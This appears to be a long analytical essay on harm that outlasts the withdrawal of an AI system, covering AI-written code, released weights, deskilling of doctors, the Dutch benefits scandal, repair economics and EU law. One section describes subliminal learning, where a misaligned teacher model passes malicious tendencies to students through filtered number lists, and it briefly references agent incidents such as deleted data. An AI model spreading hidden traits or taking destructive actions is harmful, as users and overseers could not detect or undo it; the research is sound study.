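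For stock harm, the long survival of AI-written code is good news only if the code is sound, because a faulty line that nobody changes keeps its fault. Changing a line doesn't necessarily fix it either, since only about a third of the later changes were bug fixes.

### Why the studies disagree

To learn about faults in code, researchers need to know why developers changed it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, examined 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and sorted the changes by purpose. Developers changed AI-written and human-written code about equally often, but they corrected the AI-written code at a 46% higher rate.

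A higher rate of correction could mean that AI code contained more faults, or that developers found its faults sooner. In the formula for stock harm, more faults would raise r and faster correction would raise k, which have opposite effects on the total. Xia and Miller also ran automatic checkers on the code as it entered each project, and found that AI contributions introduced more security weaknesses. That suggests a higher r, at least for security. AI code also needed more maintenance of all kinds in projects that accepted more changes without review, about 6% more for each increase of ten percentage points in unreviewed changes. This is a correlation, and such projects may differ in other ways.

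The difference in corrections may depend on how researchers identify a correction. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman and his co-authors repeated five published study designs on their own data. Changing a single measurement choice altered each design's result. For Xia and Miller's design, the finding about corrections depended on the method used to classify changes.

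Simple keyword searches are especially unreliable for this purpose because agents often sign their work "Co-authored-by", which matches a search for the security term "auth". Language models did much better, agreeing with human judgments about as well as two people agree with each other.

The measured share of code that later changes also depends on whether researchers count lines or sets of changes. Rahman and colleagues give an example in which one set of changes adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, while 99 other sets add ten lines each that nobody touches. In that example, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the sets.

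*Revisiting* reports 88 analyses with different combinations of such choices. Code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code whatever the choices, though the size of the difference varied. Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when they treated every line as independent. After allowing for lines in the same project often changing together, only three analyses found this, which is no more than chance would produce. A half-life from any one of these studies is therefore a rough guide.

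In every version of the analysis, people made most of the later changes to AI-written code, so withdrawing an agent leaves most of the maintenance to the people who were already doing it. When an agent does make a change, it is nearly always the agent that wrote the code, and that part of the work would stop.

### From discovery to repair

A security flaw stays exploitable until somebody finds it, the software's maker fixes it, and users install the fix. Programs also reuse one another's code, so a flaw in a shared component remains in every product that includes the old version, even after the component's developers have corrected it.

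*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives figures for the second delay, based on 1,417 notices by the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, and AI has so far not shortened it noticeably. The figures cover software of all kinds and exclude flaws that were never found or never fixed, so the whole lifetime of a typical flaw is likely to be longer.

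Attackers can be much faster. In the same study, among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed as exploited within 90 days of their public record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. An insecure query might therefore do no damage for two years, then a great deal in the week after the flaw becomes public. The formula's constant g averages over both periods, and a developer who saw no damage in the first months could easily underestimate it.

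Insecure code normally builds up gradually, but it can grow without the model if programmers copy a faulty component into new projects faster than others repair it.

### Released weights

A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can be stored in ordinary files. If a developer publishes them, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer. The developer can remove the official download and offer a corrected version, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. A licence could require people to delete their copies, though the developer would struggle to find out who had complied.

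After a developer withdraws a hosted model, the code it wrote and the effects of its actions remain. If the developer released the weights, every copy of the model remains too. A copy can go on insulting its users and writing insecure code, so even the flow harm continues.

Suppose everyone who wants a flawed model downloads it on the first day. It does f units of flow harm a day at first, and its use halves every six months as people move to newer models. The total flow harm is then about 263f, whether the developer removes the official download after one day, after four, or not at all. For a hosted model, cutting the exposure from four days to one removed three-quarters of the harm. Withdrawing released weights quickly helps only to the extent that people have not yet downloaded them, or that a warning persuades existing users to switch.

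People also modify the models they download, often by fine-tuning them (training them further on their own examples). Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, compares two ways of doing this. A user who puts the new training into a small separate component can remove that component and get the original model back exactly. If the training changes the model's own weights instead, nobody can reliably restore the earlier behaviour without a saved copy, because the same weights serve many behaviours at once.

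A company that has fine-tuned a flawed model in the ordinary way has to get a corrected model and repeat its own training, because it can't simply subtract the flaw from the model it has. To do this, it needs to have kept its training examples. Developers also need saved copies to roll back their own models. OpenAI could restore the March version of GPT-4o only because it still had it.

### Flaws that pass to later models

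A model's flaw can also persist after the model is withdrawn, through the text it has written. Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student trained on insecure code from its teacher will probably write insecure code too. Withdrawing the teacher does not remove that code from the training data. In this case, developers can at least look for the bad examples and remove them.

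Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that this may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, they told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything but correctly formatted numbers, and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the owl instruction. Training raised the share of the time it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction did not show the same shift.

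A fondness for owls is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a dangerous trait. They trained the larger GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had this teacher produce lists of numbers, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave malicious answers to almost 10% of a set of open-ended questions, including recommendations of violence. The original model gave none, and the comparison students gave them less than 1% of the time.

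Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount d in the direction of some trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output changes when each weight changes. On any given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and d is

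d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. So copying the teacher on any task, including lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at least not away from them. The argument covers one small step, whereas real training takes many, so it makes the result less surprising without predicting how strong the effect will be.

The argument also fails if the student starts from different weights, because J no longer connects the student's outputs to the teacher's. The experimental results were consistent with this. Training Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same weights. Transfer also failed when the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt without training it on them.

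The effect is fragile even between copies of the same model. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it largely to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words or numbers. Leaving those places out of the training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it too.

Hidden transfer is therefore mainly a risk within one developer's family of models, where a company might use an older model to write training examples for a newer one with the same starting weights. Any model, however, can learn flaws that are visible in the text of a public web page or code repository.

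Whether such a flaw spreads or dies out depends on how many later models pick it up from each flawed one. If developers train ten models on each flawed model's outputs and one in twenty learns the flaw, each flawed model produces an average of 0.5 flawed successors, and the flaw fades. If one in five learns it, each produces two, and withdrawing the original does not stop the spread. These rates are invented, and the experiments are a poor guide to how often flaws pass on when companies mix examples from many sources, because they deliberately passed a trait from a single teacher to a student.

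## What stays with people and institutions after the tool is gone?

People can pick up a flaw from an AI they work with, much as a student model can from its teacher. Researchers measure this by letting people use an AI, taking it away, and testing how they perform without it.

To show that an AI changed its users, researchers running such experiments have to compare them with similar people who never had it. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that people who do worse after losing an AI may simply be missing a useful tool. Someone whose calculator breaks is slower at sums, but no worse at arithmetic than before.

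### Copying an AI's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to play doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue samples and decided whether each had more dark or light cells. Some also saw a recommendation from a simulated AI. In the first two experiments, the AI's recommendation was correct for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

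In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. This shows only that people follow bad advice, but the next two experiments also tested people after the AI was switched off. Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* and told some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased. The table gives error rates on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

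| Experiment | With the AI | Once the AI was off | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second (199 people) | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third (197 people) | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third, with a warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

Without a warning, about 40% to 90% of the extra errors remained after the AI was turned off. In the 2023 experiments, participants made almost no mistakes on the other samples, so they had copied one particular mistake rather than become careless in general. They also applied it to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, former AI users put an average of 2.9 of these five samples in the category the AI's bias favoured, compared with 2.2 for the other group.

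Noticing the AI's errors did not reliably protect people. In the third 2023 experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed some. In the 2026 experiment, with 243 participants, the warning may have helped. But the warned group's error rate without the AI did not differ significantly from that of the unwarned group or of people who had never used the AI.

The researchers offer two explanations for the copied mistakes. Participants may have learned the AI's rule, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again. Inattention could pass within minutes, whereas a learned rule might last until people see evidence that it is wrong. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because participants took the unaided test in the same session, and the whole 2026 task took about 13 minutes. Such a short test can't support Vicente and Matute's 2023 claim that biased advice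 can influence behaviour "in the long term".

These participants were students and online volunteers doing an easy, invented task. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a later study in which medical trainees also repeated an AI's bias when they worked alone. The same trainees were slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right, so they had also gained something useful from working with it.

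### Losing a skill

Studies of more general skills disagree. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave about half of 585 participants an AI to help with fraction problems. They did better while they had it, but once it was gone, they solved 71% of the last three problems, a lower share than the comparison group. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomized experiment, found no such harm. Its less educated participants scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on follow-up questions if they had used an AI earlier. The results may depend on whether people use an AI to learn a task or to avoid doing it.

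Most of the evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

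Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

With the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. If the AI did cause the decline, a centre that withdrew it would at first have dropped to about 22.4% instead of returning to 28.4%, because removing the software would not immediately have reversed the change in its users.

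There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took on more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after unusually high rates. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

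In a letter to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job once the AI was spotting growths for them. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals allow a decline in the skills doctors would need without AI. They recommend regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed proper trials.

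*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, from Poland. But that study didn't measure what remains after the AI is withdrawn, because its doctors were still using it on other days.

### What happened when doctors stopped using the AI

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more in 29.7% of patients before, 31.5% with the AI, and 30.0% after. Neither experienced nor less experienced doctors did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill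 like the Polish one may disappear after the AI is removed.

That may be right, but the trial can't show a recovery, because it has no results without AI from the middle period. The doctors may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any. The Polish and Norwegian results are also less contradictory than they look. For experienced doctors, both studies' confidence intervals include reductions of 11% to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, although the studies counted slightly different growths. And three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

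A longer study in a single centre is also reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in what they detected without AI, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But the research team included developers of the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

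### How quickly do these effects fade?

None of these studies estimates a half-life for a copied bias or a lost skill. To do so, researchers would have to test people without the AI at least twice after taking it away, and test a comparison group at the same times. The comparison group has to be retested too because, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues explain, a gap between the groups may close either because the former AI users recovered or because the other group got worse.

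The Norwegian trial gives rough evidence against a large loss of skill that fades slowly, but it can't rule out a small loss or one that was gone within weeks. For the experienced doctors, the average colonoscopy in the last period came less than about four and a half months after the AI was removed. In four months, a loss with a half-life of one month would shrink to a sixteenth of its original size, while one with a half-life of a year would still be about four-fifths as large.

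Even a long study can't show what remains after an AI is withdrawn if participants keep using one. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants became worse over four weeks at judging without help whether new items were true, but they used an AI in each session, so the study measured how the effect built up and not how it faded. Changed beliefs may last longer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a conversation with an AI that corrected misconceptions about psychology and still had an effect two months later.

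### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A doctor can relearn a skill with practice, but a wrongful decision stays in force until somebody reverses it. Such decisions did serious damage in the Netherlands, where the tax administration's fraud-flagging algorithm counted dual nationality as a sign of risk and so disproportionately flagged families with a migration background.

Frimpong takes his figures mainly from the parliamentary inquiry's 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and from Amnesty International. The administration wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the inquiry found that it had broken basic principles of the rule of law. Its demands for repayment drove some families into debt or bankruptcy. In more than 1,600 cases, youth-protection services removed children from their homes, which Frimpong describes as a secondary result of the families' financial and administrative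 troubles. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, by its own figures, it had compensated fewer than half of the victims it recognised.

These figures cover the whole scandal, and Frimpong does not separate the algorithm's share from that of officials and the law. The algorithm flagged claims as suspicious, but the administration treated parents as fraudsters and demanded repayment, and other services then decided to remove children. In the formula for stock harm, the algorithm affected r, the number of families wrongly accused each day, as well as which families were accused. The repayment rules and the way officials applied them largely determined g, the damage to each family.

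If the accusations were spread evenly over the years from 2013 to 2019, there were roughly 4,000 a year. Withdrawing the algorithm a year sooner would have spared that many families only if the administration had accused nobody wrongly without it. Under the same rules, the same officials would also have harmed innocent people if they had chosen claims by hand or at random, though perhaps fewer of them and with less discrimination. Similarly, some of the families whose children were removed might have lost custody anyway, and only a comparison with similar families who were never accused could show how many.

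The record of compensation is also unclear. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon algorithms, reports that the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each falsely accused family. That is compatible with Frimpong's account only if many of the payments came after the 2021 figures. Paying 26,000 families that amount would cost €780 million, but a family that had repaid €40,000 would still be €10,000 short.

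### AI debris

The table lists Frimpong's six kinds of AI debris and the auditor's question he gives for each. The last column adds what would probably have to happen for each kind to end.

| Kind of debris | Question for the auditor | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people the system never affected still distrust the institution? | Time and better conduct, perhaps |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? | Appointing someone |
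| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | Practice or training |
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | Correcting or deleting them |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | Redesigning the workflow |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? | Reversal and compensation, in part |

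One failure can leave several kinds of debris. In the Dutch case, the families' losses were equity debris, and the government's resignation was a sign of legitimacy debris. One kind can also occur without another. For example, an institution may know exactly who is responsible for repair and still have lost the public's trust.

Frimpong's other main example, Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, is much weaker evidence. Recruiters reportedly looked at its scores without relying on them alone, and a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. They may have kept favouring the same kinds of applicant after the tool was withdrawn, but this is an inference, since nobody has documented what happened next. Frimpong treats this lack of documentation as informative, because journalists reported the tool's bias in detail but almost nothing about its effects on the company.

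He also proposes a 13-step decommissioning protocol. An organisation first defines what will trigger a withdrawal. It then preserves the system's outputs and the decisions based on them, records what people actually used the system for, and reviews failures and near misses. Next, it checks for contaminated data, leftover routines, lost skills, distrust and unequal harm. After that, it continues to let people challenge past decisions, names someone responsible for the remaining risk, and makes corrections. Finally, it informs the public and records the lessons for future purchases.

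Preserving the model's outputs is probably the most urgent step. Once a provider has retired a hosted model, nobody can rerun it to see how it would have scored an applicant. If the organisation has also deleted its logs, it may never find out whom the model harmed. A fast rollback should therefore include saving those logs, or it could make repair harder.

Frimpong does not test the protocol on a real withdrawal, and he doubts that many organisations would adopt it voluntarily, because they would have to produce evidence that victims could use against them while competitors who keep quiet avoid that risk. He expects it to work only if regulators or large customers require it and if the law protects people who report failures in good faith, as it does in aviation. Otherwise, the organisations that use it would be those with the least to hide.

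*The Fall of an Algorithm* suggests that such doubts are justified. When organisations abandoned an algorithm already in use, most did not reconsider the decisions they had made with it. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at rejected résumés and agencies did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations. After protests, however, British exam boards withdrew the school grades an algorithm had assigned and replaced them with teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, three people whose care benefits an algorithm had cut received $460,000 in a settlement, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing. No organisation in the study made amends for psychological or other non-material harm.

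The 40 cases are campaigns that attracted some attention, so they are not a random sample. An organisation that quietly drops a system nobody has complained about has even less reason to review the system's past effects.

### What fades without help

Copied biases and lost skills are the harms most likely to fade on their own, because people who work without the AI get practice. But practice only corrects mistakes that people find out about. A programmer whose code crashes knows right away that something is wrong, but a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't.

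Recovery also requires having had the skill before using the tool. Even the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it started. A doctor who had trained with AI from the first day might have to learn to work without it. An organisation has the same problem if its experienced staff leave while the tool is in use and their replacements never learn to do the task without it.

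Even a temporary loss of skill can do lasting harm. Suppose a clinic does 200 colonoscopies a month without AI, and detection is six percentage points lower for three months. About 36 patients then go home with an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found. The doctors may later regain their skill, but those adenomas remain unless they disappear on their own or a later examination finds them. Measuring only how fast the skill returns would miss most of this harm.

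Records and debts remain until somebody corrects or cancels them. If a tax office's files wrongly mark a parent as a fraud risk, the entry is still wrong ten years later, and other officials may have relied on it in the meantime. A citation that a chatbot invented stays in every document that repeats it until somebody checks the source. For such residue, β is close to 1 until an organisation decides to look for it.

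Some harm lasts for the rest of a person's life. A government can cancel a family's debt, pay compensation and correct its records. But a child who was taken away at four and came home at nine has still spent five years apart from their parents.

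## Can the damage left behind be repaired?

People can rewrite an insecure query, cancel a wrongful debt or correct a false record, but nobody can give a child back five years with their parents. Where repair is possible, it is a second way to control residue, because it removes or makes up for what has already gathered, whereas a rollback only stops more from arriving. In the formula for stock harm, a rollback shortens T, and a repair that removes residue raises k.

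### What a repair is worth

The faulty model from the earlier calculations writes ten insecure queries a day for four days. Each query does one unit of damage a day, and the queries have a half-life of 30 days. About 38 remain on the day of the rollback, and without repair they will do about 1,650 more units of damage.

Suppose a repair team starts that day and removes queries at the same rate as they disappear on their own. The decay rate doubles, so the half-life falls to 15 days and the remaining damage halves to about 830 units. Completing the rollback a day sooner would have prevented only about 430 units of stock harm.

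The team has to rewrite only 19 queries, because the other 19 still disappear without its help. Each rewrite therefore prevents about 43 units of damage, which is g/k, the average damage a query would still have done. Finding and fixing a query should take no more work than that damage is worth. If the team has to check 100 harmless queries for each insecure one, and each check takes work worth half a unit, it does 50 units of work to prevent 43 units of damage. With a half-life of a year, the same work would prevent about 527 units per query and be well worth doing.

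Delay also matters less when the residue lasts longer. Starting a month late halves what the team saves if the residue's half-life is 30 days, but reduces it by less than 6% if the half-life is a year.

### Steady prevention or periodic clean-up

A company that releases a new model every few months may keep adding to the damage that withdrawn models leave behind, so it has to decide how much to spend on prevention and how often to clean up. Keohane, Van Roy and Zeckhauser (2007) studied this choice for things like landfills, roads and reservoirs in *Managing the quality of a resource with stock and flow controls*.

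In the paper's model, the quality of a resource, x, starts at zero and falls at an average rate μ, with random ups and downs. A manager can slow the average decline to μ − a through abatement, with each additional unit of a costing more than the last. The manager can also pay a fixed sum C to restore quality to zero, however far it has fallen. Real clean-ups often have similar economies of scale. Harvard's chemistry department could ship five gallons of hazardous waste for $95 or a 55-gallon drum for $320, so waiting for a full drum cut the cost per gallon from $19 to about $6.

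Let J(x) be the value of all future benefits, minus costs, when quality is x. The manager should restore the resource as soon as

J(0) − J(x) = C

because a fresh start is then worth what it costs. Until then, the manager should abate up to the point where a little more would cost as much as the improvement is worth. The best amount of abatement rises as quality falls, then drops again shortly before a restoration. The paper compares this to a bridge, where filling cracks is a waste of money if a replacement is due soon.

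| Situation | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Damage arrives slowly and steadily, or prevention is cheap | Mostly prevention, with rare clean-ups |
| Damage arrives fast or erratically, or prevention is expensive | Mostly periodic clean-ups, with some prevention |
| Repair costs rise steeply with the amount of damage | Possibly prevention alone |

A simpler version without chance, fading or discounting shows how the two controls interact. Suppose AI tools add one insecure query a day to a company's software, each query does one unit of damage a day, and a security review that removes all of them costs 1,250 units. With a review every τ days, the average daily cost is

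τ/2 + 1,250/τ

which is lowest at 50 days, when it comes to 50 units. If better testing halves the number of new insecure queries, the best interval becomes about 71 days and the cost falls to about 35 units. Testing therefore saves 29%, whereas without any reviews it would have prevented half of the damage. Keohane and colleagues prove a general version of this: when restoration is possible, the best amount of abatement is lower, or at most the same, at every level of quality.

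This result is convenient for AI developers, but it holds only if the clean-up works and the decision-maker bears both the damage and the cost of repair. Usually the developer controls how much new damage arrives, while its customers suffer the damage and do the repairs. For cases where many firms cause the damage and a government cleans it up, the paper proposes charging for each unit of new damage an amount equal to the harm it will go on to do. If the damage arrives fairly steadily, the revenue roughly pays for the clean-up. A charge on insecure queries would be hard to set, since somebody would have to know which model wrote each query and how long the query was likely to last.

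The fixed cost C suits a security review, which costs about the same whether it finds ten flaws or a hundred, but not wrongful decisions, because a caseworker has to reopen each file separately. Prevention alone may then be the best policy in the model. That conclusion is about future policy, and it is a poor reason to leave a wronged family in debt.

The manager also has to know how bad the damage is. In an earlier version of the paper, simulations suggested that the best time to rescue the California condor was when about 160 birds were left. By 1967, when the government first listed the species as endangered, there were only a few dozen, and large-scale captive breeding began in the 1980s. Under the model, the best choice for a manager who finds out this late is to restore immediately.

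### A refund is not an unsent payment

The model treats restoration as a return to the starting point, which is often impossible. The same problem arises in databases, which group related changes into transactions, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. Until a transaction is complete, the database can cancel it and put back the old values. Afterwards, other programs may already have acted on the new balance, so cancelling the transaction could cause new errors. The usual remedy is a compensating transaction, a new transaction that offsets the old one, as when a bank refunds a payment.

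Suppose an AI agent pays €5,000 to the wrong supplier on Monday, and the supplier returns the money on Thursday. If the company's rent payment failed on Tuesday because its account was short, the company still owes a late fee. Full compensation has to cover such losses too, and they tend to grow the longer the money is missing.

Stopping further loss achieves less than either restoration or compensation, though it is often the quickest thing to do.

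| Residue | Stop further loss | Restore | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong supplier | Block further payments | Cancel it before the bank completes it | Refund it and cover the fees |
| Insecure query | Take the web page offline | Rewrite the query before anyone exploits it | Pay people whose data was stolen |
| Wrongful debt | Suspend collection | Cancel the debt and correct the file | Pay for what the family lost meanwhile |
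| Published private record | Take down the copy | Impossible once someone has read it | Pay damages |

Restoration is not always the better choice even where it is possible, since putting back a saved copy can erase other people's later work.

### What repair requires

Repair starts with records of what the model did. For code, this might be the project's version history, if the assistant signed its changes. For an agent, it is the log of its commands. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing past agent runs, which was possible only because it had kept the records. Keeping such records reduces customers' privacy, but a provider that deletes their conversations after a month can't later work out who received insecure code.

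Next, somebody has to find the people affected. A provider may know which company used its model but not who that company's customers are. The provider also has to reach someone who can act. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach didn't reach such a person for more than a day.

Whoever repairs the damage then needs authority to make the change. A provider can alter its own model at any time, but it has no right to edit a customer's software or a tax office's files. PocketOS owned its deleted data, but only its cloud host could restore the data.

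Repair also takes money and working time, often from people who did not cause the damage. A repair may come too late if an attacker finds the insecure query first.

A weak step anywhere in this process limits the whole repair. If records identify 90% of the insecure queries, the provider reaches the owners of 70% of those, and half of these owners act, only about 32% of the queries get fixed. Perfect records would raise this to 35%, while persuading every contacted owner to act would raise it to 63%.

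### What developers plan for, and what they have done

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides a developer's immediate response to a released model that turns out to be dangerous into containment, which limits the spread of the incident, and remediation, which fixes the underlying fault in the model. In the paper's example, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling that person's account may contain the incident, but not if the design is already circulating widely. Remediation is still worthwhile then, because it stops the model from helping others do the same.

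For the recovery stage, they propose that the developer:

- test the repaired model thoroughly, ideally with outside auditors, before restoring service, and retire it if no reliable fix exists;
- alert regulators and other developers where appropriate;
- notify customers, starting with those whose work is critical to safety;
- consider refunds or credits;
- investigate the root cause and why earlier checks missed it.

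They also recommend arranging substitutes in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts that guarantee uptime should have exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

This is a sensible plan for restoring the service, but it includes almost nothing about repairing the damage the model has left behind. Notices and refunds come closest, and O'Brien and colleagues call best practices on refunds for downstream applications and their users "unclear". The gap is understandable, since they were writing about catastrophic risks from hosted models, and in 2023 few companies let AI agents change their systems.

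Developers' responses to the 2025 and 2026 incidents described earlier have much the same gap. Anthropic compensated users by resetting usage limits, and xAI directly repaired what was left behind by removing Grok's posts, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes any attempt to find the decisions or code that its faulty version had left behind. The cloud host, not the developer of the agent or the model, made the most complete repair when it recovered PocketOS's database.

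This pattern probably has more to do with what developers control than with bad faith. A developer can fix its own model within hours without asking anyone, but most of what the model leaves behind belongs to other people.

### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

*Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines "withdrawal" as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. It defines "recall" as getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or "disabling the use" of it. A provider that switches off a hosted system has therefore recalled it in the legal sense.

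Recalling an AI system does not remove any hazardous code the system has already written, because the definition of a recall covers only the system. A toaster recall, by contrast, gets the hazard out of people's kitchens.

*Article 20* of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including those used to select job applicants or assess benefit claims. A provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the rules must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The article does not require anyone to tell the people the system has harmed, or to reopen decisions based on its output.

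These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits algorithm that an agency bought in 2026 could run for almost four years before Article 20 applied to it.

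Article 79 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers any AI system that presents a risk. If a national authority finds that such a system breaks the Act, it must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Because the high-risk requirements have been postponed, these orders will presumably be based for now on the Act's bans and transparency rules. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An order under Article 79 could stop a system from making more of these images, but the article has no procedure for removing those already in circulation.

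When a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the remedy concerns only the system. The European Commission's *Article 82* requires the company to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk".

The 2026 amendments help preserve records. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, presumably including ChatGPT. It can order a company to keep data and documents that show whether it complied with the Act. These records could also help anyone trying to repair the damage trace it, but the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so victims can't count on seeing it.

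The amended Act also leaves data-protection law in force, and that law gives people a right to have false personal data about them corrected. This right covers only one kind of damage left behind, and usually helps only after someone has noticed the error.

### Liability for what remains

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, deals with the damage a product does. It replaces a 1985 law and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, will apply to products released after 9 December 2026. It therefore does not cover OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

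The new directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). It covers both installed software and software that runs on a provider's servers, but not free, open-source software from non-commercial developers (IAPP, *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, 2024). A developer that publishes model weights without any commercial purpose might therefore fall outside it, even though nobody can roll back a model once its weights are public.

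People can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged or destroyed property, and for the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. The EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) shows that the original proposal covered more data, excluding only data used "exclusively for professional purposes". The final wording seems to exclude files that a freelancer uses for both work and private life.

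| Rule | When it applies | Reaches the AI system | Reaches the residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if high-risk | No |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Since August 2026 | Yes | No |
| AI Office's power over records | Since 2026 | Yes | Only by preserving evidence |
| Data-protection law | Already in force | Only if it processes personal data | Yes, for false personal data |
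| Product Liability Directive | Products released after 9 December 2026 | No | Pays for some of the damage |

Liability does not end when a company withdraws its product, so the directive can cover harm that appears long after a rollback. But many of the losses described so far would not qualify. PocketOS could not have claimed, because the directive protects people, not companies. A family like those in the Dutch benefits scandal could not claim for a wrongful debt alone, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Someone whose psychiatric illness was caused by a chatbot might have a claim, but would still have to show that a defect in the product caused the illness.

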